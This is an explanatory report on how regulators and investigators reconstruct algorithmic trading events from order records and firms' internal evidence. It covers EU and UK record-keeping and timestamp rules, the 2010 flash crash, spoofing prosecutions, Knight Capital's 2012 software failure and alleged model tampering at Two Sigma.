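ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, an AI manager might at first put up to 5 percent of the fund into one company, and each weekly recalibration might raise that by 0.2 percentage points. After a year, the manager would put up to 15.4 percent into one company, about three times the figure the firm tested. The firm would miss this if it compared each version only with the previous week's, so it has to compare each one with the last version it tested.

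Firms also disagree about what counts as one strategy. ESMA says some firms might treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others might claim to have thousands. It defines a strategy as decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective and results in observable trading behaviour. This matters for transaction reports because a code can stand for a strategy. If the firm grouped twelve models together as "European share selection", the code PENSEL04 would only narrow the search to those twelve.

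### High-frequency records and clocks

RTS 6 requires the most detailed order records only from high-frequency traders. These firms must record each order in a set format immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. The format has 28 fields for the initial decision or the client's order and 35 for the orders the firm sends out. The fields include the time of the decision to deal, codes for the responsible people or algorithms, and a sequence number for each event.

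Some of these fields would help explain the Northgate cancellation. The event code shows whether the firm or the venue cancelled the order, and another field shows whether the order carried an instruction not to trade against the firm's own orders. But no field gives the reason for a cancellation, so the record would not show whether SLICE11's own rule or the trader's cap caused it.

The Northgate order would fall outside this regime. According to ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017), the high-frequency format is compulsory only for algorithmic trading with the firm's own money, on a trading venue and in liquid instruments. A firm that invests for a pension fund keeps its order records in a different format, although it may use the high-frequency one if it also does high-frequency trading and its regulator agrees. The firm therefore doesn't have to keep the most detailed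 records for the public fund's orders, even though far more people may have a stake in them than in a firm's own trades.

The clock rules have changed more than the others. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) repealed RTS 25 from 2 March 2026, after legislators moved the legal basis for clock rules from MiFID II to MiFIR and extended the rules to companies that publish trade data. Firms must be able to identify exactly where in their systems they apply a timestamp, and must review their compliance at least once a year.

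Under the European Commission's annexes to that regulation, high-frequency traders must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time and record events to a tenth of a microsecond, rather than the one microsecond required by the old standard. Venues must also keep their clocks within 100 microseconds if their systems respond within a millisecond, or within one millisecond if their systems are slower.

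The extra digits help to put events in order within one firm's log, but they help less when comparing logs from different firms. Two high-frequency traders' clocks can still lawfully differ by 200 microseconds, although two US brokers' clocks can differ by 500 times as much. RTS 25 had a catch-all category that required one-millisecond timestamps for other algorithmic trading. The annexes that the Commission adopted in June 2025 have no such category, so it is unclear what limit applies to an algorithm like SLICE11.

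### What the UK kept

The UK copied these rules into its own law when it left the EU, and most of the record-keeping duties are unchanged. The UK version of Article 25 has the same five-year periods but lets the FCA write the standards on venues' order records. The UK also kept RTS 6, including the record of material changes. Better Regulation's *Article 28 Content and format of order records* lists the five-year rule for high-frequency traders as in force. The conditions for algorithm codes are in the FCA's handbook.

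EU and UK rules are starting to diverge on some details. The EU's repeal of RTS 25 does not affect the UK's own version, so a firm that trades in both London and Paris has to check two clock standards. ESMA's guidance on material changes also does not apply in the UK. On transaction reports, the two regulators are moving in a similar direction. To support its plan to shorten the period for corrections, ESMA cites the review of the UK regime, in which the FCA favours targeted requests for older data.

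### The Northgate order under both systems

A regulator looking into the Northgate order would find the answers in different places on each side of the Atlantic.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the 1,200 shares? | Central database, as a customer code | Transaction report |
| What happened to the other 1,800? | Central database | Exchange B's records, on request |
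| Which child orders came from the same parent order? | Central database | The firm's records, on request |
| Which algorithm or person chose the stock? | The adviser, on request | Transaction report |
| Which algorithm placed the child orders? | The broker, on request | Transaction report for those that traded, venue records for the rest |
| Which version was running? | The firm, on request | The firm's change records, on request |
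| Why did it buy? | The firm, on request | The firm, on request |

The US system links an order's steps centrally, which makes it much better for following activity across many firms and exchanges. In the case of the trader who bluffed with buy orders at one broker and sold through another, a European regulator would receive a transaction report for the sale but none for the cancelled orders, and might never think to ask the venue for them. Requests take longer if the venues are in different countries, because each answers to its own national regulator. European venues and firms also run their own surveillance, but a firm can see only its own part of the pattern.

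The European labels are more useful when the regulator wants to know what produced a suspicious trade. The firm also has to tell the regulator by the end of the next working day that PENSEL04 chose Northgate Rail, so it can't easily blame a different program or a departed employee if the purchase turns out badly. A US adviser asked the same question two years later may have forgotten the facts or have an incentive to misstate them.

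Adding an algorithm code to US reports would probably be easier than building a central order database in Europe, since US firms already report almost every step. But regulators would still rely on the firm's word, because the firm assigns the code and decides which algorithm was primarily responsible. Exchange B can confirm that it received an order marked PENSEL04, but not that PENSEL04 made the decision.

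## What have investigators reconstructed from order records?

Investigators have used order records to reconstruct a market crash second by second, identify traders who entered orders they meant to cancel, and time trading races that last a few millionths of a second. They have had much less success agreeing on causes. Several groups studied the same minutes of the 2010 US flash crash and explained it differently. Five US agencies spent nine months studying a twelve-minute episode in 2014 and found no single cause.

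### Five months to rebuild one afternoon

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of the loss in the next fifteen. No news could explain it. Some shares moved far more than the index. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

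Twelve days after the crash, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC already had price and volume data on more than 19 billion shares, and the best quotes on each exchange for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. The preliminary report offered six working hypotheses but no definite cause.

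Many traders suspected that buyers had withdrawn, leaving nobody to trade against orders to sell immediately. To check this, the staff needed the order books, which list all the orders waiting at every price, not only at the best prices. The SEC described the work in the Federal Register (2012) when it adopted Rule 613.

The CFTC had an easier job than the SEC because the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, trades on a single exchange. CFTC staff had analysed its full order book by early July. SEC staff needed nearly five months because US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues.

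The staff first tried to combine the existing audit trails, and could link enough records to follow the trading in one stock. But they could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. If a broker's records and an exchange's records both contain the Northgate order for 3,000 shares, with nothing to show they are the same order, the market seems to have buyers for 6,000. The staff eventually used order book data from four exchanges, with more than 5.3 billion records, but these covered only an estimated 90 percent of the day's activity.

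The records established that buying interest in E-mini futures dried up before buying interest in the shares or in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. That sequence is consistent with a crash that began in futures and spread to shares, but it doesn't prove it, because the same worry could have reached both markets and shown up in futures first.

The final report, released on 30 September 2010, centred its account on one very large sale. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, which buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of the contracts at first, as did other buyers. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the waiting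 buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

The report was still open to different interpretations. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the report that "there was no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a market already short of buyers when the sale began.

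### The same trades, several explanations

*The Flash Crash*, published in 2017 by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, is the most detailed study of who traded in the E-mini. It uses the CFTC's records of every regular trade on 6 May and the three days before. The records include the buyer's and seller's account codes and a sequence number that orders trades within the same second. More than 15,000 accounts had traded.

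The exchange doesn't classify its traders, so the researchers sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as a Fundamental Seller if it traded at least 10 contracts in a day and its net sales were at least 15 percent of its trading volume that day. This definition could cover both a pension fund protecting its portfolio and a speculator acting on a hunch. Among the accounts that traded constantly and held small positions, the researchers classified the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders.

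Together, those 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They bought as prices began to fall. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and prices fell further.

A draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The published version reports that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. It draws no causal conclusions, because falling prices lead traders to sell and their selling lowers prices. High-frequency traders could have made the crash worse without changing their behaviour, because always selling quickly when prices drop may do little harm on a calm day and a lot in a crash.

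Other researchers studied different aspects of the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several of their accounts. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara measured how likely market makers were to be trading against better-informed traders, and found warning signs that appeared hours before the crash. Traders normally keep the prices of the E-mini and SPY together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, and Menkveld and Yueshen argued that this link broke down. Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds hit by the most extreme prices tended to be those whose trading was spread across more venues.

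People disagreed even about how the large seller had traded. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the seller's algorithm never submitted orders that would trade at once, which would mean it waited for buyers to accept its prices. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the seller, Waddell & Reed, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. Records that identify the account can settle this kind of disagreement, but not whether the crash would have happened if the fund had sold more slowly.

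Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the crash in the data feeds. Reports of SPY trades were increasingly delayed from about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and prices started to recover right afterwards. This timing could mean that traders withdrew because they no longer trusted the data, or that the data fell behind because trading was so heavy.

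The records are consistent with all these explanations because they can't show whether the crash would have happened without the fund's sale. Analysts also can't rerun the afternoon because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, they don't have the specifications of the algorithms that were trading and can't reproduce the human traders' decisions. The researchers built a simulated market in which a large sale can produce a crash, but they acknowledge that their model is not the only possible explanation.

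The disagreement is also partly about what "cause" means. The sale could have set off the crash, high-frequency traders could have deepened it, and a shortage of buyers could have made it possible. Which explanation is emphasized still matters for policy, because one supports limits on large sell programs and another supports rules for market makers.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based futures trader, and alleged that he had contributed to it. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. His program typically kept 2,400 contracts for sale, 600 at each of four prices a little above the best offer, which made the market look full of sellers.

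Trade records omit orders that never trade, so data like those used by Kirilenko and colleagues could not have revealed Sarao's unexecuted orders. The exchange's order messages had included those orders since the day he entered them.

The government had to show what Sarao intended. It also claimed that his orders had moved the market, relying on an analysis by an expert, Terrence Hendershott, which suggested that a surplus of sell orders well away from the current price had a significant effect on later prices.

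Aldrich and colleagues tested this with the full stream of E-mini order messages on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. They compared the price change in each five-second interval with the balance of buy and sell orders in the interval before. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the prices Sarao favoured was associated with a later fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). Even if Sarao's orders had that effect in every interval for three and a half minutes, they would have accounted for little more than half a basis point of the roughly 500 that the E-mini fell in the minutes before the pause.

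The effect was also statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, as one would expect if Sarao's program happened to be active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

This is strong evidence against a direct effect, but an average over 34 days is weaker evidence about a market close to panic. Aldrich and colleagues concede that other algorithms might have been watching for sell orders deep in the book and might have driven slower traders out of the market. Nobody could disprove that afterwards. Overall, they think Sarao probably didn't cause the crash and could not have foreseen it if he did.

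Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The plea settled the question of his intent, but not what caused the crash. Prosecutors had evidence of his intent beyond the pattern of his orders, because he had asked for software that would cancel an order if the market came close to it.

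### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond ranged over 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. It had moved further within a day only three times since 1998, each time because of a major policy announcement. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., it fell 0.16 points and recovered. The disappointing retail sales figures released at 8:30 a.m. could hardly explain a fall and recovery an hour later.

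The *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC examined the sharp swing in Treasury prices on October 15, 2014, and came out nine months later. The staff had trade data for individual participants from the main markets in Treasury bonds and futures, and could measure how many orders were waiting and which types of firm had placed them. They found no single cause in the data.

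The staff ruled out several possible causes. They found no sale comparable to Waddell & Reed's. There were several large trades between 8:30 and 9:33 a.m., but they were no larger than on other days, and the staff found no sign that a large trade, order or change of position directly caused the swing. Investors had not suddenly changed their minds either, since each group's holdings changed only modestly during the twelve minutes. High-speed firms trading their own money did more than half of the day's trading, and their share rose when prices were moving fastest.

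Both main groups of firms became more cautious. The high-speed firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller quantities. The banks widened the gap between their prices, and for a time they offered almost no bonds for sale on the electronic platforms. With fewer orders waiting, an ordinary trade moves the price further. This helps explain why prices could swing so far, but not why they rose and then reversed.

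The staff noticed that a burst of cancellations just before 9:33 a.m. slowed the futures exchange's processing of orders, and that firms traded with themselves more than usual. The report leaves open whether either was related to the price swing. Self-trading also shows how little a record can reveal about purpose. A firm that runs two programs may buy from itself by accident, while another may do so deliberately to create an appearance of activity, and the trades would look the same in the record.

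The staff may have found no answer partly because they lacked data. They called their data an incomplete snapshot, and traders can also bet on interest rates through swaps and other products. But more data might not have helped if the swing had no single cause. Suppose each firm's program offers fewer bonds whenever other programs do. A small reduction by one firm could then spread to all of them within seconds. Full order records would show every firm cutting back at nearly the same time, and the first firm might have had an ordinary reason. To recognise the feedback, investigators would need to know the programs' rules, which are not in the records.

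Outsiders can't easily check the staff's work. US law prohibits publishing individual firms' futures trades and positions, so the report gives only anonymous totals.

The Treasury episode also slightly weakens the case for blaming the 2010 crash on one seller. It shows that prices can move sharply and reverse within minutes without an unusually large order. An investigator who finds such an order near the start of a crash has a plausible cause, but may stop looking too soon.

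### What failed orders reveal

Even complete order books leave out some of what traders tried to do. An order that must trade immediately or be cancelled never enters the book if it arrives too late to trade, and failed attempts to cancel an order don't appear there either.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,200 Northgate shares at €19.98 on Exchange B when news pushes the price up elsewhere. Two fast firms try to buy at the old price, and the market maker tries to withdraw its offer.

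| Microseconds after the first message | Message to Exchange B | Result | In order-book data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firm X: buy 1,200 shares at €19.98 | Trades | Yes |
| 4 | Firm Y: buy 1,200 shares at €19.98 | Too late | No |
| 7 | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late | No |

The exchange's messages show that Firm Y lost a race and that the market maker was trying not to sell. Someone with only the order-book data would see an ordinary trade, in which the market maker seems content to sell at €19.98.

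Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used exchange messages to measure how often trading firms race each other. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering the shares in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They looked for moments when several firms tried to trade or cancel at the same price almost simultaneously, and some succeeded while others failed.

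Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute in each of the largest 100 shares. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about 20 percent of all trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

These races are too short to reconstruct from the firms' own logs, because two firms' clocks can lawfully differ by many times the length of a race. The exchange can put the messages in order because it timestamps them all itself.

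The classification still involves some inference. Two firms might send orders within microseconds of each other for unrelated reasons, although coincidence is unlikely to explain so many cases. Investigators should request messages as well as order books, because the messages show whether the market maker tried to cancel. That could matter a great deal in a dispute over who took advantage of whom, and the information is lost if an exchange saves only its order book.

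### From pattern to accusation

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail, US investigators often struggled to find out exactly when a suspect had traded. The blue sheets usually gave the date of a trade but not the time, and the same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. According to the Federal Register, staff had to combine the blue sheets with an exchange's audit trail and the broker's order records to find the exact time. This could take many months, and some investigators gave up. The SEC now uses the Consolidated Audit Trail to investigate suspected spoofing and similar schemes.

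In December 2022, the SEC brought a case against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, and an associate, Alan Williams. It alleged that Billimek told Williams about his employer's large orders before they reached the market, and that Williams traded first and closed his positions after those orders had moved the price. The two allegedly made at least $47 million. The SEC said its staff had used the audit trail to identify Williams's suspicious trades and trace them to Billimek. Billimek later pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case.

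Order records suit front-running cases well. Anyone can get ahead of one large order by luck, but luck becomes a poor explanation when it happens repeatedly with the same asset manager. The records don't show a tip passing between two people, so that evidence has to come from phones, payments or witnesses.

A larger case in India depends more on inferring purpose from trades. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, issued an interim order accusing the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating share indices. SEBI had begun looking into the firm in April 2024, after press reports of a US lawsuit over a lucrative strategy the firm used in India. It examined, minute by minute, the firm's trades in shares, futures and options on days when index options expired.

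SEBI's main example was Jane Street's trading on 17 January 2024. In the morning, the firm bought about $525 million of bank shares and futures on them, which SEBI said pushed up an index of bank shares. Meanwhile, it built an options position about seven times as large as those purchases that would profit if the index fell. Later, it sold the shares and futures. By SEBI's calculation, it lost about $7 million on them and made about $88 million on the options. SEBI argued that the purchases made no economic sense except as a way to move the index.

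Jane Street rejected the accusation and described its trading as basic index arbitrage. By its account, when the options and the shares implied different prices for the index, the firm bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other. Such trading helps keep prices in the two markets consistent, and a loss on one side is normal if the other side makes more.

SEBI and the firm largely agree about the trades but disagree about the reason for them. SEBI's best argument is the difference in size, because an arbitrageur would usually buy and sell roughly equal amounts. On SEBI's figures, most of the options position was an unhedged bet on a fall. But the records can't rule out that the firm had a genuine reason to expect a fall. Documents about how the firm designed the strategy would be better evidence of its purpose.

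In an interim order in July 2025, SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and required it to hand over about $567 million in alleged unlawful gains. The firm deposited the money in an escrow account within two weeks, and SEBI then let it resume trading. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. Because the order was interim, its findings are allegations and not a final ruling.

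### How far order records can go

Order records are good evidence, within limits, of the sequence of events, who placed the orders, their quantities and any patterns in them. The sequence is most reliable when all the events happened on one exchange. The records usually identify an account, which may cover several programs. Quantities are exact only for the orders in the data, and the SEC's reconstruction of the flash crash missed about a tenth of the activity. A pattern becomes more convincing each time it recurs, provided the investigator didn't select only the days that fit.

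Investigators can only infer a trader's purpose from these facts, and the inference is safe only if the innocent explanations are weak. Cancelling most of one's orders, for example, proves very little, because most child orders from ordinary brokers' algorithms never trade in Beason and Wahal's data. Sarao's cancellations were suspicious because of where he placed the orders and how consistently he kept them from trading.

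To work out what caused a sequence of events, investigators have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They can compare the day with other days or build a simulation, but either estimate depends on whether the market behaved the same way under stress as it normally does. Cause is easier to establish for a single program than for a whole market, because investigators may be able to obtain the program's code and settings and sometimes run it again.

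## How have investigators found out why an algorithm traded as it did?

Investigators who have explained a program's trades have mostly relied on evidence from inside the firm, such as code, settings, deployment records, internal messages and the programmer's testimony. They could learn from order records that something odd had happened and when, but not why. At the broker Knight Capital, the cause was an old piece of software on one server. In Michael Coscia's spoofing trial, the explanation came from the program's design. At the hedge fund firm Two Sigma, US authorities allege that the cause was stored numbers that an employee had secretly changed.

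### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August its order router, SMARS, took in 212 small parent orders from customers and sent out millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

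Knight traded more than 397 million shares that morning, an average of almost 1.9 million for each small customer order. Someone with only the order records could tell that something had gone wrong, but not whether the cause was a typing error, a break-in or a software fault. The explanation began with events nine years earlier.

Knight's router had a feature called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as child orders traded, and Power Peg stopped sending orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop sending orders when the parent order was full.

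In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting that came with an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server.

The router ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the same flag started Power Peg on the eighth.

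Suppose a customer wanted 500 shares and Power Peg bought 100 at a time. It should have stopped after five purchases, but without a working counter it would have kept sending orders until someone intervened. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The account also held positions from several sources,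 so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

Knight's technology team then made things worse in one attempt at a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg there too. Removing the newest code is a sensible first guess when a system fails on the day of a launch. A list of the code installed on each server would have pointed them to the eighth.

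The SEC's order doesn't link each finding to specific evidence, but readers can usually infer from a finding what kind of record would show it.

| Finding | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| Knight moved the counter in 2005 | History of changes to the code |
| Nobody retested Power Peg | Test records, and interviews with staff |
| The new code reused the old flag | The old and new source code |
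| The technician missed the eighth server | Files on each server, and deployment logs |
| A system reported the fault before the market opened | Saved emails |
| Staff removed the new code from seven servers | Deployment logs and internal messages |
| The router bought and sold far more than customers had ordered | Order records at Knight and the exchanges |

Of these, only the exchanges' order records would exist outside Knight. The evidence inside the firm was also easy to lose. The obvious repair was to install the correct code on the eighth server, which would have overwritten the best evidence of what went wrong unless Knight had saved a copy first.

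Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. The SEC (2013) described it as the first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges.

### Secret changes at Two Sigma

A firm can also make unintended trades while running the approved code on every machine, because a model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the stored numbers that the code reads. Two Sigma, which manages more than $60 billion, combines forecasts from many models to decide what to buy and sell. It required each new model to add predictions that its existing models did not make.

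The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that Jian Wu, who built models at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least fourteen of them between November 2021 and August 2023, making them replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. In a parallel criminal case, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025) that Wu changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them.

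An invented example shows how changing one number could do this. Suppose a firm's existing models predict that Northgate Rail will rise by 2 percent, and a new model predicts 2.5 percent. To avoid counting the same prediction twice, the firm subtracts the old forecast from the new one and adds only the remaining 0.5 points, for a total of 2.5 percent. A parameter turns this subtraction on (1) or off (0). If someone changes it to 0, the new model adds the full 2.5 points, the total rises to 4.5 percent, and the firm buys too many shares. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code. The new model would also look better than it was, because it would get credit for predictions the firm already had.

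According to the SEC, Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies. This cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Stempel reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Two Sigma used Wu's models more often because it believed they were different enough from its other models. Authorities say Two Sigma paid him $23.5 million in 2022.

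This was possible because employees had unrestricted access to the stored parameters. The SEC alleged that Two Sigma waited four years to address vulnerabilities its staff had noticed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). In January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC also accused it of violating a rule that protects whistleblowers. Such protection matters for reconstruction because employees can tell outsiders that a parameter store exists, and outsiders who don't know about it are unlikely to ask for its logs.

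Two Sigma began to investigate in 2023, after employees noticed that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than expected. They had found a symptom in the forecasts. Several ordinary records could have shown the cause much earlier:

- a log of every change to a stored parameter, with the user, the time, and the old and new values
- a hash of the parameters the firm had approved, compared each day with a hash of the ones in use
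- a record of which data the modeller used in each test, since prosecutors allege that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform

The software that stores the parameters has to write the change log automatically. A log of approved changes, like the one that RTS 6 requires in Europe, would not have included Wu's alleged changes, since someone altering a model in secret doesn't ask for approval. Comparing the two logs is still useful, because any change without a matching approval is suspicious. The SEC could count the models and date the conduct, which suggests that some history of the changes survived. If so, Two Sigma may have had much of the evidence all along without checking it.

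The history also has to keep old values. Prosecutors say that after the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu changed the parameters again to conceal what he had done. If a system stored only the current value, restoring the approved value would erase the evidence.

Order records would have been little help, because every trade came from a genuine order from a firm that was allowed to place it, and even a European transaction report would have shown the same algorithm before and after the change.

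In a court filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025), Wu blamed the firm's inadequate controls on a feud between its founders. His criticism of the controls is close to the SEC's, but it doesn't explain who changed the models or why. Prosecutors charged him in September 2025 with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. They described him as a fugitive at the time, so no court had yet tested their account.

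### What Michael Coscia asked his programmer to build

Knight's investigators needed to explain an accident, but prosecutors in a spoofing case must prove what a person intended when he placed an order, because a 2010 US law forbids bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Coscia, a futures trader, faced a seven-day jury trial over his trading in the autumn of 2011.

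Judge Ripple's 2017 appeals court opinion, *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round of trading in copper futures. Coscia's program offered five contracts for sale slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at three rising prices, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. Next it bid for five contracts at a slightly lower price and offered 184 for sale above that. The apparent supply pushed the price down, the small purchase went through, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. The program repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

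The exchanges' records showed that 35.61 percent of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, compared with 0.08 percent of his large ones. Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, while other high-frequency traders left 65 percent of theirs for that long. A compliance director from another exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at a single rate.

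Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could trade with them, and some people did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, so frequent cancellations could not distinguish him from honest traders.

The program's design was much harder to explain away. Jeremiah Park, who wrote it, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and help to "pump" the market. Park said the program cancelled the large orders in any of three circumstances:

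- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds
- part of a large order had traded
- the small order had traded completely

Together, these rules cover almost everything that could happen to a large order. The program cancelled whatever remained of the large order if the small order filled, if someone began to trade with the large order, or if time ran out. A large order could trade in full only if someone took all of it before the program reacted.

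The legal question was whether this differed from ordinary conditional cancellation. A trader may lawfully place an order and cancel it if conditions change, and each of Coscia's triggers was technically a later event. The court answered that a lawful trader wants the order to trade in some circumstances, whereas Coscia intended from the outset to cancel all his large orders. When the CFTC asked him in an earlier deposition why the program protected the large orders from trading but not the small ones, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the rules reduced his risk. That could explain why he cancelled large orders once they started to trade, but not why he placed more than 450,000 of them when he so rarely let them trade.

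The jury convicted Coscia on all counts, the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in August 2017. The court relied on the evidence as a whole and said no single piece necessarily proved spoofing. But at the appeal hearing, Judge Ripple singled out Park's testimony as critical to showing intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). Park could explain the purpose of the trading, which the order statistics had shown to be abnormal.

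This method of proof works only if a person specified the behaviour. If a trained model learned to place and cancel orders in the same way because doing so was profitable, there might be no programmer who had been asked for a decoy. Prosecutors would need evidence that the people running the model knew what it was doing.

### Should regulators be able to read the code?

By 2015 the CFTC wanted easier access to this kind of evidence. Its proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have required certain automated trading firms to register, preserve their source code and give it to the agency without a subpoena. The proposal also included detailed risk controls. The commissioners issued it unanimously in December 2015 and issued a revised version in November 2016.

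Knight illustrates the case for giving regulators access to code. The fault was in its router's code for seven years before it did any damage, so a regulator who had to wait for an incident could not have found it in time. Written descriptions were not a good substitute. The market access rule required Knight to keep a description of its risk controls, but the SEC found that an early version left out a trading group that produced a significant share of its orders. Knight did not add another trading desk to the description until July 2012, almost a year after the deadline. Code is also easy to replace, so an agency that asks for it late may receive a newer version than the one that traded.

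But Knight's own programmers had missed the fault, and a few government inspectors reading code from many firms would probably have missed it too. The argument that firms replace their code supports requiring them to keep old versions, but it doesn't show that the regulator should be able to collect the code without a subpoena.

Firms objected mainly to the CFTC's proposal to obtain their source code without a subpoena. A trading firm's code can contain its whole strategy, and a competitor who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it. A hacker or departing employee might take a copy held by a government agency. A subpoena also lets a firm contest or narrow a request before handing anything over. Brian Quintenz, a CFTC commissioner, called the proposed access a "likely unconstitutional" overreach in a statement published with the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*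 (2020).

In June 2020 the commission voted three to two to withdraw the proposal. It also decided not to pursue other rules that would compel firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. The two dissenters mostly defended the risk controls. Rostin Behnam argued that objections to a few ideas were no reason to discard the rest, and Dan Berkovitz conceded that some elements "may have been a bridge too far".

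At the same meeting, the commission voted four to one to advance a replacement proposal, according to *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), a report by FIA, the futures industry's trade body. The proposal's three principles, none of which concerns a trading firm's old code, would require exchanges to make rules against disruptions caused by electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

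The firms had the better argument about routine access. The government convicted Coscia without it, and an agency that already has suspicious order records can get a subpoena without much difficulty. Losing the preservation requirement mattered more. The code would have stayed with the firm, so the requirement posed much less danger to trade secrets, and a subpoena is useless if the firm has deleted the material the agency wants.

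### Reading the code and running it again

With an ordinary algorithm, an investigator who has the code and settings can read the rule that produced a trade and then test that reading. Nobody could run such a test for the flash crash, but for Knight, investigators could load the eighth server's software onto an isolated machine, give it a flagged order for 500 shares and connect it to a simulated exchange that fills every order. The program should keep trading past 500 shares. If they then restored the counter and the program stopped at 500 on a second run, they would have good evidence that the missing counter caused the excess trading.

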